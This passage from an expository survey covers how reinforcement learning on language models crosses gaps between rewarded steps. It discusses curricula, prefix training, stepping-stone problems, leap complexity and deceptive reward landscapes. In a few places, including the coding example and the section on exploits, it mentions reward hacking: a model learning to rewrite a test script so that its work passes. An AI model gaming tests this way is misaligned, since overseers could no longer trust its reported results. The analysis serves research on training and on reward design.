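When there are several paths, a planner with subgoal rewards reaches the goal after fewer sweeps but may never find the shortest path. Suppose one route takes 40 steps with a subgoal every five, and another takes 20 steps with no subgoals. The planner can follow the long route after five sweeps, but information about the short route takes 20 sweeps to reach the start. With a reward only at the goal, the planner finds the shortest path but needs many more sweeps.

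Value iteration visits every state in every sweep, so it never has to find the goal by luck. A language model learns only from the rollouts it samples, so the bigger saving comes from shortening the search. In the lock example, rewarding each digit cut the search from a million attempts to about 60.

### Starting near the goal

A curriculum changes the tasks and can leave the reward unchanged. The familiar kind moves from easy tasks to hard ones, such as having a model practice on short programs before long ones. This works if the easy tasks teach something that makes success on the harder ones more likely. Results on combining separately learned skills are mixed, so that benefit is not guaranteed.

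The other kind starts near the goal and works backward. Suppose again that the six-digit lock gives a reward only for the full code. If the policy is given the first five digits, it needs about ten attempts to find the sixth. If it is then given only the first four, it needs about ten more to find the fifth, because it has already learned the sixth. Working back to the start this way takes about 60 attempts, as many as with a reward for every digit.

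A backward curriculum requires a way to start the learner near the goal, which usually means already having a solution. Many training problems in mathematics and programming come with one. It is also easy to start a language model partway through a solution by adding the beginning of the solution to the prompt and letting the model continue.

### Practicing on half-finished solutions

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried this on 256 hard mathematics problems, each of which their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they took a human-written solution, tested beginnings of various lengths, and kept the shortest that let the model succeed at least once. Half of the training prompts contained the problem with this prefix and an instruction to build on it, and the other half contained the problem alone. They never trained the model to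 reproduce the prefix.

The results below are for the original problems, without a prefix.

| Training | Attempts correct | Problems solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 7.42% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 13.55% | 32.89% |
| POPE | 15.50% | 42.53% |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.00% | 12.37% |
| Fine-tuning on prefixes plus the model's own successful completions | 5.14% | 24.50% |

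The prefixes mostly increased the number of problems that the model could solve at all, and raised the share of correct attempts only a little. Standard reinforcement learning did better than one might expect on problems with no success in 128 attempts. This may be because the starting model could already solve some of them occasionally and had failed all 128 attempts by chance, as its score of 0.57% suggests. Mixing in easy problems without prefixes also made the hard ones harder to learn.

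Fine-tuning on the full solutions did badly here, although a little supervised data had been very effective in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Qu and colleagues explain that human solutions differ greatly in style from the model's own reasoning, so imitating them disrupts what the model can already do.

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used the model's own rare successes. They selected 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. They trained on the resulting 3,000 prefixed problems together with the 1,000 originals, a method they call PrefixRL.

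The strongest alternative tested was fine-tuning on the same solutions, followed by standard reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with about half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. With equal computation, its accuracy on the original problems was 45 percentage points higher for Llama and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B. Prefixes written by a Qwen model worked about as well for Llama as Llama's own.

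The paper's theory connects to the distance of a strategy. For an idealized version of the method, the gap between the trained policy and the best one is at most on the order of

√( KL(μ‖π₀) / T ),

plus an error from estimating values with finite samples. Here T is the number of updates and μ is a policy that reproduces the correct solutions. If those solutions came from sampling the starting policy until it succeeded, μ is the starting policy restricted to successes, and the divergence is −log p for a success rate of p. That is the distance of the successful strategy. At p = 10⁻⁶ it is about 14 in natural units, so the number of updates grows with 14 and not with a million. The million is still there in the cost of finding the first solution. Prefixes can't remove that cost, but they ensure that someone pays it only once. The paper also constructs a worst case in which standard training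 needs a number of rollouts that grows exponentially with the length of the solution, while training on prefixes learns the steps in reverse with a number that grows only polynomially.

### Why the prefix can be taken away

Setlur and colleagues found that training only on problems with part of a solution supplied as a prefix raised accuracy on the original problems, an effect they call back-generalization. This could not happen if the policy stored separate probabilities for every state, because training from the middle of a solution would not change how the policy begins one. Accuracy rose first for prefixes close to the trained lengths, then for shorter ones, and finally with no prefix, so training partly reproduced a backward curriculum without anyone scheduling shorter prefixes. The transfer took much longer when all the training prefixes were very long, with measurable gains after about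 800 steps.

One explanation is that a reasoning model often goes back over earlier steps, so while it continues from a prefix it also practices parts of the solution that the prefix already covered. Qu and colleagues tested this by telling the model not to restate or refer to the prefix. The model then solved more problems with prefixes but did worse without them, as the explanation predicts.

Setlur and colleagues think overlap alone does not explain it, and point to shared parameters. They trained on prefixes from single problems and tracked how often certain methods appeared in the answers. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations used it. Its use then fell steadily, while a method based on a theorem of Dirichlet became more common, after appearing in fewer than 2% of attempts. The same shift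 appeared in answers to the original problem, on which the model never trained. Both explanations may be right, and these observations cover only two problems, but the observations suggest that a stepping stone can lead to a strategy its designer did not have in mind.

The prefix can also come from a different problem. In the same paper, the starting model solved each of two related problems less than 1% of the time, even with 32 attempts. After training on the first with the second's solution in the prompt, the model solved the first 63% of the time within four attempts, and the second, on which it had not trained, 60% of the time. Direct training on the first problem reached only 18%. The advantage disappeared when the prompt contained an unrelated problem instead.

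### Models that write their own stepping stones

A model may be able to invent a helpful related problem. In *Asking the Right Questions* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote an easier question related to a hard problem. A second model answered the easier question, then tried the hard problem with the question and answer in its prompt. This setup, called ARQ, does not train the second model.

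The researchers generated 20 questions for each problem in three competition mathematics sets and measured how much each question helped the solver. The best question raised the solver's success rate by an average of 13 percentage points when the question writer reasoned at length, and by 5 points when it reasoned briefly. They chose the best question using half of the attempts and measured its effect on the other half, so luck in the selection doesn't explain the gain. Choosing the best of 20 unrelated questions brought no improvement.

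Most of that benefit depends on knowing which question to use. Many of the generated questions made the solver worse, either because they were misleading or because the solver answered them incorrectly. Without selection, the questions raised success on the hardest set only from 69.8% to 72.8%, slightly below the 73.2% from letting the model revise its own solution. However, questions that helped a large model also helped smaller models, about as much as questions selected specifically for the smaller models.

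Hu and colleagues also trained models to write better questions. Using 918 older competition problems, they scored each question by the solver's success after seeing it, then fine-tuned on the best questions and on comparisons between good and bad ones. This raised the average benefit of Qwen3-8B's questions from 0.6 to 3.1 points. With the strongest question writer, writing three questions in sequence instead of one raised the average success rate by another 3.9 points. Writing each question as a step toward the previous question, instead of toward the original problem, gave erratic results.

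ARQ needs an answer key to tell good stepping stones from bad ones. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses agreement among the model's own answers. Its method, STONE, has the model attempt each training problem eight times and selects the problems on which at most six attempts agree. For each selected problem, the model writes three easier ones and attempts each of them eight times. STONE keeps up to two of these easier problems, each with at least six matching answers.

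The model is then trained by distillation, in which a student learns to match a teacher's probability for each token. Here the same model serves as both. The teacher's prompt contains the problem and worked solutions to the easier problems, while the student's contains only the problem. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this raised average accuracy from 41.0% to 54.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 43.6% to 66.3% for Qwen3-8B when the models answered without a long reasoning trace. The published version of the method, which gives the teacher the correct solution to the original problem instead, gained only 5.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 8.5 for Qwen3-8B.

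The published version used a different training recipe, but stepping stones still did better, by 9.3 and 13.0 points, when both methods used the same recipe. When the models could reason at length, the gains were much smaller (2.7 and 3.1 points), and with matched recipes it hardly mattered what the teacher was shown. On a third model, Gemma 4 E4B, stepping stones did only as well as the correct solutions.

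Oddly, the easier problems barely helped the teacher solve the original problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that a full solution ties the teacher's scores to one path the student can't see, whereas worked examples help the teacher judge the steps the student actually takes. An audit by a stronger model found that 78% of the stepping stones used in training were well posed and correctly answered, compared with 27% of the rejected ones. The training never rewards a correct final answer. This limits the claim that reaching a distant strategy requires rewarded steps, because that claim is about reinforcement learning, which a developer can combine with other kinds of training.

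### Solving every step and still failing

All these methods assume that a model that can complete each step can complete the whole task. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 354 mathematics problems and six models with between 8 and 671 billion parameters. Another model divided each problem into milestones with known answers. Each of the six models attempted every milestone as a separate problem, then the full problem with no help, with a list of the milestones, and with both the milestones and their answers.

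In 33% to 48% of cases, depending on the model, it solved every milestone at least once in eight attempts but still failed the full problem under all three conditions. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%.

These shares probably overstate how common the failure is, because the researchers built the set from problems that one 8-billion-parameter model had failed despite solving the separate milestones. Some milestone lists also left out a necessary step. The researchers gave another model 18 problems that they had judged to be real failures of combination, along with all the milestone answers, and it solved 16 at least once. One of the other two was a clear failure of combination, since the model solved both milestones in all eight attempts but failed the full problem all eight times when given both answers.

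The milestones did help in many other cases. Of 38 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had failed, 45% were solved with the right list of milestones and 13% with a list from another problem. In a programming test with ten tasks, the share of attempts that passed rose from 6.5% with no help to 41.2% with a list of steps and 88.8% with working helper functions.

Wang and colleagues also compared two training runs from the same starting model, which solved 21.5% of the 354 problems at least once without help. Rewarding only correct final answers raised this to 29.9%, while also rewarding milestones raised it to 27.1%. The milestone run had half as many rollouts per step and some supervised training beforehand, so the comparison can't show which reward is better, but it gives a reason to doubt that rewarding milestones is enough. The tests of separate milestones leave out the final step, which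 combines their results, so a model that has learned every other step must still find the final one by sampling.

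## How large a gap between steps can be

A milestone is useful only if the learner can get from it to the next one. In the six-digit lock, widening the gap between rewards from one digit to three made the search more than 30 times longer.

Neural networks show the same pattern on a family of tasks simple enough to analyze. The analysis covers supervised learning, where the network sees the right answer to every example, so it only partly applies to reinforcement learning.

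### Staircases

Suppose the input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1 at random. The output depends on only four of them, z₁ to z₄, and the network doesn't know which four. Compare two possible outputs, a sum and a single product:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

z₁z₂z₃z₄

A learner that has identified only z₁, z₂ and z₃ still predicts the product no better than chance, because z₄ is as likely to flip the sign as to leave it alone. The learner has to find all four numbers together, and a list of 100 numbers contains about 3.9 million sets of four. The sum is easier because z₁ by itself predicts part of the output. Once the network uses z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ easy to detect, which in turn makes z₃ easy to detect. Researchers call such a sum a staircase.

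In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) measure the size of the steps with a number called the leap. For each possible order of the terms, they count how many new variables each term adds and take the largest count. The leap is the smallest of these largest counts across all orders. The staircase adds one variable per term, so its leap is 1, while the product adds four at once and has leap 4. In z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇, the terms add one, two and four variables, so the leap is also 4.

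The network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts it slightly after each example. If every step uses a fresh example, a function with leap k takes about

d^max(k−1, 1)

steps. For d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Output | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |
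| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | 10,000,000,000 |

Adding a single well-placed intermediate term can therefore eliminate most of the training otherwise needed. By this measure, adding z₁z₂ to the four-variable product helps as much as adding the whole staircase.

The exponent comes from the size of the learning signal. At the start of training, the gradient's correlation with the relevant variables in a product of k variables is about d^(−(k−1)/2), which is 1/1,000 when k is 4 and d is 100. Detecting a signal that small despite the randomness of individual examples takes roughly 1,000², or a million, examples.

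In a simulation with d = 100, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 units on a sum whose terms contained one, five, nine and fourteen variables. The error fell in drops with flat stretches between them. The network learned the first term in roughly d steps, each of the next two in about d³, and the last, which adds five variables, in about d⁴.

Intermediate terms help a learner only if it can change its internal features. Kernel methods, which fit weights to a fixed set of features, need at least on the order of d⁴ examples to learn the four-variable staircase, the same as for the product alone.

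The general formula is a conjecture. It assumes independent inputs, a number of relevant variables that stays fixed as d grows, and a fully connected network with random starting weights, and it allows for rare exceptions. The 2023 paper proves a version for a two-layer network learning certain functions of normally distributed inputs, with the layers trained one after the other and limits on the size of the weights. An earlier paper in the series proved, for an idealized very wide network, that the staircase takes a number of steps proportional to d and that the four-variable product takes more.

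Wide leaps may need fewer examples if each example is used several times. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that repeated passes over a fixed dataset would lower the number needed to about d^max(k/2, 1). For the four-variable product that would be 10,000 examples instead of a million, while the staircase would still need about 100. The conjecture is about the number of examples, not the amount of computation. Reinforcement learning on language models mostly draws new rollouts from the current policy, which is closer to training on fresh examples.

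The intermediate terms resemble rewards for partial progress, because learning any of them reduces the error. But a reinforcement learner would also have to find the right outputs by sampling.

### Long tasks with a reward only at the end

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies gaps between steps in reinforcement learning itself. The prompt lists L operations, and the model must apply them one after another to a starting state, which is one of d possible states. The reward is 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the intermediate states.

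The model is a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the network behind language models. One part applies an operation to a state, and the researchers fix this part in advance so that it works almost perfectly. The other part, called attention, selects the operation to apply next. Attention starts with its weight spread about evenly over all the operations in the prompt, and the model only has to learn to pick the right one at each step.

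When L is below a certain constant, training with this reward provably succeeds in a number of updates polynomial in d. When L is more than twice that constant, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small in L. Supervised training on the intermediate states still works for these longer tasks because it corrects each step separately.

The gradient is flat even though the model is regularly rewarded. With d possible states, an untrained model reaches the right final state about once in d attempts, so with 100 states about 1% of rollouts earn full reward. In nearly all of these, the model applied wrong operations and reached the right state by chance. They are barely more likely than failed rollouts to contain the right choice at any given step, so reinforcing them teaches the model almost nothing. A gap can therefore be wide even when rewards are regular, if the useful behavior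 doesn't make a reward noticeably more likely.

The proof gives a formula for how the gradient depends on length. Let Δ be the model's probability of the right next state minus its probability of any one unrelated state. For tasks of length L, the gradient is roughly proportional to

Δ^L (1 − Δ).

The factor Δ^L is roughly the chance of getting every step right, and 1 − Δ is the room left to improve. A few values show how much their product differs between short and long tasks.

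| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 0.00000000000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

These figures use the same Δ for every length. In the actual model, a longer prompt divides attention among more operations, so Δ is lower on longer tasks and the contrast is greater.

### Relays and plateaus

Training sets usually mix short and long problems. This model uses the same attention weights for every length, so practice on five-step tasks also improves each step of a fifteen-step task. In the table, when Δ reaches 0.9, the five-step tasks still provide a strong gradient and the fifteen-step tasks have begun to provide one. Huang and colleagues call this a relay, because the longer tasks take over before the gradient from the shorter ones fades. It produces an easy-to-hard curriculum even though nobody schedules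 the tasks.

If the next length is much greater, the model performs the short tasks almost perfectly before the long ones provide a usable gradient. By then, the gradient from the short tasks has nearly vanished too, because it contains the factor 1 − Δ. As with the habit discussed earlier, earning almost full reward leaves little pressure to change. The model's attention keeps improving, but so slowly that success on the next length stays near chance for a long time. Once the success rate reaches 1%, it climbs quickly to 99%.

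The theory measures the spacing by R, the ratio between one length and the next. When R is large, each plateau lasts about d^(C−1), up to factors that both cases share and logarithms. When R is a modest constant of at least 2, it lasts at most about

d^(CR/(C+R) − 1).

The constant C describes how strongly the fixed part of the network responds to its input. If C were 6 and R were 3, the exponents would be 5 and 1, so with 100 states the plateaus would differ in length by a factor of 100 million. The theorems hold in the limit of very many states, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

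Even the long plateaus end in polynomial time. With long tasks alone, the gradient at the start is exponentially small. Adding short tasks makes the long ones learnable, even when the spacing between them is wide, because the short tasks train the skill that the long ones need. Similarly, each term in the staircase reuses the variables of the terms before it. A rewarded behavior that shared nothing with the next one would not narrow the gap, however often it was rewarded.

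Huang and colleagues simulated a version with 96 states. Training on 5-step tasks alone succeeded, but when they trained on only 15-step or only 45-step tasks, success barely changed. When they trained on all three lengths together, success improved first on the 5-step tasks, then on the 15-step tasks, and then on the 45-step tasks. When they combined only 5-step and 35-step tasks, success on the 35-step tasks stayed near zero for the whole run.

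### Multiplying long numbers

The same researchers tested the idea on real language models by asking them to multiply two N-digit numbers, with N setting the difficulty. Only the exact answer earned a reward. They trained the models for 1,000 updates with eight rollouts per prompt.

How large a gap training can cross depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, learned three-digit or four-digit multiplication to over 90% accuracy within 100 updates, and the skill carried over to neighboring lengths. When trained only on five-digit multiplication, it stayed at zero accuracy throughout. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned from four-digit, five-digit or six-digit problems alone, and each of these runs improved its accuracy on numbers of up to nine digits.

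Each model also trained on mixed lengths. The small model trained on either every length from three to nine digits (narrow spacing) or only three, six and nine digits (wide spacing). The larger model trained on either four, six and ten digits (narrow) or four, ten and eighteen (wide). With narrow spacing, performance on each length began to improve soon after performance on the one below it, and the models made some progress even on the longest. With wide spacing, performance plateaued for a long time on the middle length and stayed at zero on the longest for the whole run.

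The comparison is fairest for the small model, since both of its mixtures end at nine digits. The larger model's widely spaced mixture also had a harder top level (eighteen digits instead of ten), so the spacing alone can't explain the difference.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory varies only the length of a task. A hard problem may also require a rare skill, an unfamiliar context, or a search among several plans. In the coding example, a model that learns to solve longer programming problems may be no closer to rewriting the test script, because rewriting the script isn't a longer version of the same task.

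### Training without easy examples

A second group of theorists, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), reached a similar conclusion with a different task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The prompt lists, in arbitrary order, the links of two separate chains of n points, and then gives a point on one chain. The model must name the last point of that chain. It can write down other points along the way, and its attempt ends when it names the end of either chain. It earns a reward only if it ends on the correct one.

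A model that wanders at random ends on the correct chain about half the time, so rewards are even more common here than in Huang and colleagues' task. Whether the model can learn from them depends on how far from the end the examples start. Suppose the model has a 20% chance at each step of making a long jump, for instance to the other chain, and after a jump is equally likely to reach either end. If it starts two steps from the end, it avoids jumping 64% of the time, so getting better at stepping forward noticeably raises its reward. If it starts 50 steps away, it avoids jumping only about once in 70,000 attempts, so improving a single step has almost no effect on its reward.

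Ran-Milo and colleagues prove both halves of this argument for a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. If a fixed share c of the examples start within a fixed distance of the end, the model learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε in time on the order of n²/(cε²). It learns this for every starting point, including ones much further from the end than those it trained on. If every example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behavior barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

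The theorem about failure assumes exact average gradients, so drawing more rollouts would not prevent the failure. The proofs also require a starting model with a slight preference for moving forward and some tendency to switch chains. The theorem about success covers only training sets that combine easy and hard examples and leave out those of medium difficulty. The researchers think this restriction is an artifact of the proof.

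They then trained language models on systems of arithmetic equations, graded by how much reasoning each question requires. Each row below gives accuracy at the hardest level, which is level 15 for one model and level 20 for the other.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, level 15 | Model trained beforehand on simpler cases, level 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only | 52.9% | 43.15% |
| All levels up to the hardest | 96.2% | 84.77% |
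| Levels up to 10 or 17 | 91.6% | 78.68% |

The researchers say the runs on the hardest level alone completely failed to generalize, but accuracies of 53% and 43% are better described as a shortfall. The theorem predicts almost no change in behavior, which is a more extreme case than these results test. They do suggest that training on easy problems helps more than extra practice on the hardest ones. In a further comparison, easy problems still raised accuracy substantially when the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training were kept the same.

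In the last row, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained only on levels 1 to 10 but solved 91.6% of the problems at level 15, five levels above the highest level for which it had received reward. But training on very simple problems alone was not enough.

### Does training take language models beyond their starting range?

These theories predict that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities when training includes suitable intermediate problems, and otherwise makes the model more reliable at what it can already do. Since 2025, researchers have argued about which of these happens in practice.

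Researchers usually measure a model's range with pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 also counts problems the model solves only rarely. A problem solved once in 256 attempts is at a distance of about 2.4, the base-10 logarithm of 256. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@256 unchanged, the model has become better at producing solutions it could already find within 256 attempts.

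Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

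They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training on 2,000 mathematics problems, with another 821 set aside for testing.

| Updates | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
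| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, but the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell slightly. The rich-get-richer effect probably explains some of the loss. Pass@256 didn't always fall, however. In a comparison of six training algorithms, it ended between 67.0% and 69.7% on the test problems, compared with 69.1% for the starting model. The evidence that training failed to widen the range of problems the model could solve is stronger than the evidence that it narrowed that range.

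The results on individual problems are much the same. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the starting model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate the starting model's score in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on some of the hardest problems. It solved 25 problems in a set of grade-school problems in fewer than 5% of attempts, and it had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a program must pass every test.

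Yue and colleagues' broader claim, that every solution a trained model finds already existed in the starting model, has less support. They measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the starting model and found them about as probable as the starting model's own more likely answers, but they analyzed only two problems. The claim is also meaningful only for a stated number of attempts because, as they note, even sampling random tokens would eventually produce a solution.

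The number of attempts in training matters for the same reason. If each update used one batch, as the settings of 128 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt imply, the run of 450 updates drew about 460,000 rollouts, or only about 230 for each training problem. If the starting model couldn't solve a problem in 256 attempts, it probably wouldn't solve it by chance during training either, so it could learn to solve that problem only if practice on other problems made success more likely.

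### At the edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested when practice on other problems does this. (Xiang Yue was not involved in the study by Yue and colleagues.) They trained small models with 100 million parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what each model had seen before reinforcement learning. The tasks were arithmetic word problems, with difficulty measured by the number of operations. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

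The models first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. They could then solve problems with 11 to 14 operations in some of 128 attempts, but they almost never solved problems with 15 to 20. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on four ranges of difficulty: 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, and 17 to 20 operations.

On problems with up to 10 operations, every run improved pass@1 but none improved pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain from well-matched training was 42 percentage points. Training problems that were too easy or too far beyond the original range did not produce such gains. Zhang and colleagues say that training works on problems at the edge of competence, which the model usually fails but sometimes solves.

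They also varied what the models had seen before reinforcement learning. The models had practiced long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but had seen at most a few two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the earlier data, reinforcement learning did not carry the skill over to it. At 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. A small amount of earlier data seems to have supplied a stepping stone that reinforcement learning could not create by itself.

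Zhang and colleagues don't think this contradicts Yue and colleagues. In their view, earlier training already covers ordinary mathematics and programming so well that it leaves little room for improvement, while artificial tasks leave more. The studies that report large gains, including Sun and colleagues (2025) and Yuan and colleagues (2025), mostly use artificial tasks.

That explains some of the difference. On MATH500, one of Yue and colleagues' benchmarks, the starting model already solved 96.2% of the problems within 256 attempts, so it could hardly improve. But it failed about a third of the 2,000 training problems in the table above, and training still didn't widen its range, so a lack of room can't explain that result. The problems may have lacked suitable intermediate levels, or the run may have been too short. Qu and colleagues' standard run, which used only hard problems, suggests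 that concentrating on them can help.

The work by Yuan and colleagues fits the same account, since the model already had the separate skills and needed to learn to combine them, which is the situation Huang and colleagues built their theory around. But how much room earlier training left doesn't obviously explain why Yuan and colleagues' work conflicts with *Select and Improve*, since both studies concern combining known skills.

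Sun and colleagues report a period of almost no reward followed by a sudden rise to near-perfect accuracy, which Huang and colleagues compare to the plateaus in their theory. Partial credit, or practice on easier versions of the task, would have given the model rewarded steps to get through the flat period. The rise would be stronger evidence that training can cross a gap without such steps if the model had neither.

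The remaining disagreement is over the general claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its starting range. Zhang and colleagues' results contradict that claim, though their models are tiny and their tasks artificial. The new abilities were, however, longer combinations of operations the models already knew, and reinforcement learning failed when the earlier data lacked something the task required. Yue and colleagues' results remain good evidence about the training runs they measured.

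### A small bridge

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on three mathematics benchmarks. Standard training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, which supports Yue and colleagues' finding. Their curriculum method raised it by 9.8 points.

Their method first samples up to 256 attempts on each training problem to measure how hard it is for the current model. It then selects ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts, and ten that it fails to solve in 256. A teacher model writes solutions to these 20 problems, and the model trains directly on those solutions. The model then goes through standard reinforcement learning on a range of problems, including enough that it can sometimes solve. The researchers repeated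 this cycle three times, measuring difficulty again each time because problems become easier for the model as it improves.

The gain doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can widen a model's range, since the teacher's solutions may have introduced methods that the model would not have found. But there were only about 60 of these solutions in total, and like the 1% of earlier data in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, they suggest that a few examples may be enough to bridge a gap too wide for sampling. Cai and colleagues also mention studies in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning widened a model's range, so the change of −0.5 points may not apply to every training recipe.

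Most of this evidence concerns solutions to individual problems, so it is an imperfect guide to exploits. The solution to one competition problem usually earns no reward on the next, so the model can find it only during its attempts at that problem. In Yue and colleagues' run, a solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have had about a 2% chance of appearing in the 230 attempts at its problem. A general habit with the same probability on every prompt would have appeared about 46 times in the whole run. Rewriting a test script could be such a habit if the same trick worked on every coding task, so training might reach it across a gap too wide for the solution to a single problem.

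## Deceptive landscapes: when rewarded steps lead away from the goal

In most of the gaps in the previous section, partial progress earned no reward. It can also lose reward. Suppose a program has five modules that all store dates as text, and it passes 80% of its tests. It would pass every test if all five stored dates as numbers, but if only some are converted, the modules can't exchange dates correctly and more tests fail. A learner that keeps only the changes that raise its score will never finish the conversion.

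### Local optima, valleys and deception

Researchers picture such problems as landscapes. Each possible behavior is a location, its reward is the height, and its neighbors are the behaviors one small change away. Which behaviors are neighbors depends on the learner. If a program edits one bit at a time, neighbors differ by one bit. A policy's neighbors are roughly the behaviors it already samples often enough to learn from.

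A local optimum is a behavior that scores higher than all its neighbors, and the global optimum is the behavior that scores highest. A valley separates a local optimum from a better behavior if every path of small changes between them passes through lower scores. The valley's depth is the smallest drop in score that a learner must accept to cross it.

A landscape is deceptive if, from most starting points, following increases in reward leads to a local optimum and away from the global one. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm won't solve it in a reasonable time. This looser definition would also cover problems whose reward is merely sparse, where almost every behavior earns the same reward, so the reward gives no direction.

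*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. If the robot is rewarded only for arriving, the reward is sparse, because the robot must take many correct actions before it earns anything. A reward for getting closer gives constant feedback, but it may lead the robot into a dead end next to the machine. It can also encourage reward hacking, such as knocking over furniture on the way.

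### A trap with five bits

The standard example of deception is the trap function. *iBOA* (2008), a paper on a search algorithm, uses a five-bit version in which the string 11111 scores 5 and every other string scores 4 minus its number of ones.

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose a learner flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change if the score doesn't fall. From any string with three ones or fewer, every improvement removes a one, so the learner ends at 00000. From a string with four ones, all five flips raise the score, but only one leads to 11111. A learner that starts from a random string reaches 11111 one time in 16 and otherwise gets stuck at 00000.

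Leaving 00000 requires changing all five bits at once. A common evolutionary algorithm flips each of n bits with probability 1/n, so with five bits it makes this jump once in 3,125 attempts, while random guessing finds 11111 once in 32 attempts. The disadvantage grows quickly with string length. According to results collected in Doerr's *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020), this algorithm needs about 1.58 × 2ⁿ attempts when only one string earns a reward, but on the order of nⁿ on a trap. For ten bits, that is about 1,600 attempts compared with roughly 10 billion.

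A trap can also make failure look like success. On a problem made of 20 separate five-bit traps, the one-bit learner solves only one or two of them on average but scores about 81 out of 100. Its score climbs and then levels off, much as it would if the learner had nearly mastered the task. With a sparse reward, the score would stay flat and the developer would know that something was wrong.

### What a policy does in the trap

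The same trap can mislead a policy even when the policy samples the best answer regularly. Suppose a policy writes each bit independently and makes it a 1 with probability q. Its average score is

V = 4 − 5q + 6q⁵.

The first two terms are the average of 4 minus the number of ones. The last term accounts for 11111, which scores 6 points more than the −1 that rule would give it. The slope is −5 + 30q⁴, which is negative when q is below about 0.64.

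At q = 0.5, the policy writes 11111 in 3% of attempts, so the best string is at a distance of only 1.5. Yet policy-gradient training with exact averages makes 11111 rarer from the first update, while the average score rises from 1.7 toward 4. Training would move toward 11111 only if the policy already wrote it in more than about 11% of attempts. With a sparse reward of 5 for 11111 and 0 for every other string, the average score would be 5q⁵, and training would slowly raise q from any starting value above zero.

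The result also depends on how the policy stores its probabilities. If it has a separate score for each of the 32 strings and starts with all of them equally likely, 11111 has the largest advantage and exact training makes it dominant. The trap works on the first policy because most strings containing a 1 earn low rewards, which reduces the same probabilities used to generate 11111.

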